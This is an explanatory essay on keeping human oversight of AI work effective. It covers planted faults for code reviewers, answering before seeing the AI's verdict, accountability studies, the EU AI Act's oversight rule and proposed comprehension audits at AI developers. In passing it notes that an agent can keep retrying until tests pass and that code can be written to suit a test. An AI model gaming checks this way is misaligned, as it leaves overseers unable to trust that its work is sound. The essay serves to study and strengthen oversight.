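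An organisation could plant faults in the changes an AI agent submits for review. The letter experiments suggest that the faults should vary widely and include the kinds that tests miss, since a reviewer who keeps finding planted rounding errors may become better at finding only those. If one reviewed change in 20 exists only to carry a planted fault, reviewers would spend about 5% of their reviewing time on such changes, and someone would have to invent believable faults and make sure none reaches customers. Individual scores would also be imprecise, since a reviewer who finds seven of ten planted faults might have a true detection rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

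### Answering before seeing the verdict

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can rely on it. In the simplest version, people give their own answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people who had to replace a high-carbohydrate ingredient in a meal. Some answered before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

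A later study of professionals, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), was less encouraging. Veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI, and those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an answer didn't lengthen the task, so the main drawback was that the radiologists also rejected good advice.

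That drawback can outweigh the benefit when the AI is usually right. Suppose it is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Answering first cuts the share of wrong answers that people accept from 60% to 40%, which prevents 20 mistakes. It also cuts the share of right answers they accept from 95% to 92%, which causes 27. Answering first is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does at least 1.35 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is clearly true for a drug that could kill a patient but probably not for the layout of a web page.

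In scalable oversight, storing a rater's first answer before they see the verdict also gives the AI developer a label that the verdict could not have influenced, even if the rater then changes their mind. The developer can then see how often raters give up a correct answer to agree with the machine. Showing raters only the evidence worked well in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study and avoids asking them to decide twice, but it doesn't produce this record.

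A code reviewer could similarly write down the likely cause of a failure before asking the agent to fix it. Nobody seems to have tested this over months of real work. If no one reads what they write, reviewers may start entering single letters, as some doctors in Riyadh did when software asked them to explain an override.

### Making people answer for their accuracy

People may check more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave people a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave a wrong instruction. People missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

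The effect of accountability is less certain among professionals. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), in which students and airline pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But conscientious people may be both more careful and more inclined to feel accountable. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) published the pilot experiment in full, they reported that holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible that an experimenter's instructions add little. With only about 25 pilots, the experiment could also have missed a real effect.

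What people must justify probably matters as much as whether they must justify anything. A reviewer who must explain every failed test to a manager has more reason to make the tests pass. Penalties for a falling autograder score have the same weakness, because they hold students accountable for the checker's verdict. Bentley's chess players, by contrast, did not become more biased when they knew the boss would read their reasons. A manager who wants failures diagnosed should therefore ask what caused them and read the answers. This takes both the manager's and the reviewer's time, and the manager must know enough to recognise a bad explanation.

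### Awareness as a legal requirement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products that already have their own safety rules. A coding agent working on an ordinary billing program would not normally count as high-risk.

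Awareness alone is unlikely to change much. DeepMind's raters and the programmers in the silent-defect experiment had all seen warnings, and many still missed the mistakes. The right to override an output is more useful, but only to someone who can tell when the output is wrong. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much an overseer has to understand.

### Auditing what people understand

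Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test directly whether staff at leading AI developers understand their own work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of completed research or engineering, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and question the people responsible for it. The meeting would resemble a thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. Participants could use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

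The depth of understanding required would depend on the subject:

| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the software behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's inner workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause all releases that depended on the work, including internal ones, until the team had filled the gaps in its understanding. After repeated failures, a unit could lose its permission to release anything, and the company could have to withdraw earlier releases. The audits would not count against individual employees, so that people would have less reason to hide what they don't know.

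A company can discover a widespread problem by auditing a random sample of its work. If a share f of randomly chosen audits would fail, the chance that at least one of n audits fails is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When a quarter would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including a failure. When only 5% would fail, the same 17 have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90. Random audits can therefore reveal that many teams don't understand their work, but they are poor at finding a single team that doesn't. They also give an imprecise estimate of the failure rate, since one failure in 17 is consistent with a true rate from well under 1% to about 29%. The auditors would use some of their audits on work that looked risky, such as changes nobody had commented on in review.

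If four people attended each meeting, 17 audits would take about 100 hours of their time. Preparation would take much longer, since auditors would need months of access to the company to study the code, the experiments and the history of the decisions. Few people outside the AI companies have the expertise. An auditor who depends on a company for income or access would also have a reason not to fail it.

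Lin and colleagues (2026), whose work Bodkin and colleagues build on, propose a minimum level of understanding called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person below it may still approve the work, but the approval no longer provides real oversight. They suggest regularly checking people's understanding without AI help, and action by the institution when people fall short. Bodkin and colleagues specify who would do the checking, how they would grade it and what would happen after a failure. Neither proposal has outcome data, and nobody has shown where the threshold lies or that these checks lead to fewer faults.

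An audit could also become another checker to satisfy. Teams might memorise convincing AI-written notes about their decisions, or choose designs that are easier to explain over ones that work better. Bodkin and colleagues would make this harder by giving little notice, asking unexpected follow-up questions and looking for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it. A team could not repeat the same examination until it got lucky, whereas an agent can keep trying until the tests pass.

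Studying for an audit is also less of a problem than writing code to suit a test, because someone who studies the code may come to understand it. The two people who questioned the AI about its finished code in Shen and Tamkin's experiment seem to have done so. If the prospect of an audit led people to study the code before they approved a change, the audit would have worked. If they studied it only after receiving notice of an audit, they would have approved the change without understanding it, and auditors would need to detect that.

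Someone who explains a design well enough to pass an audit might still miss a fault in it. In the web-game experiment, the two groups differed in how well they explained their code but not in how well they predicted the effect of a change. A company that piloted audits could test this by planting faults in later changes and comparing how many each team found with its audit result. If the teams that passed found no more faults than those that failed, the company would have little reason to halt a release over a failed audit.
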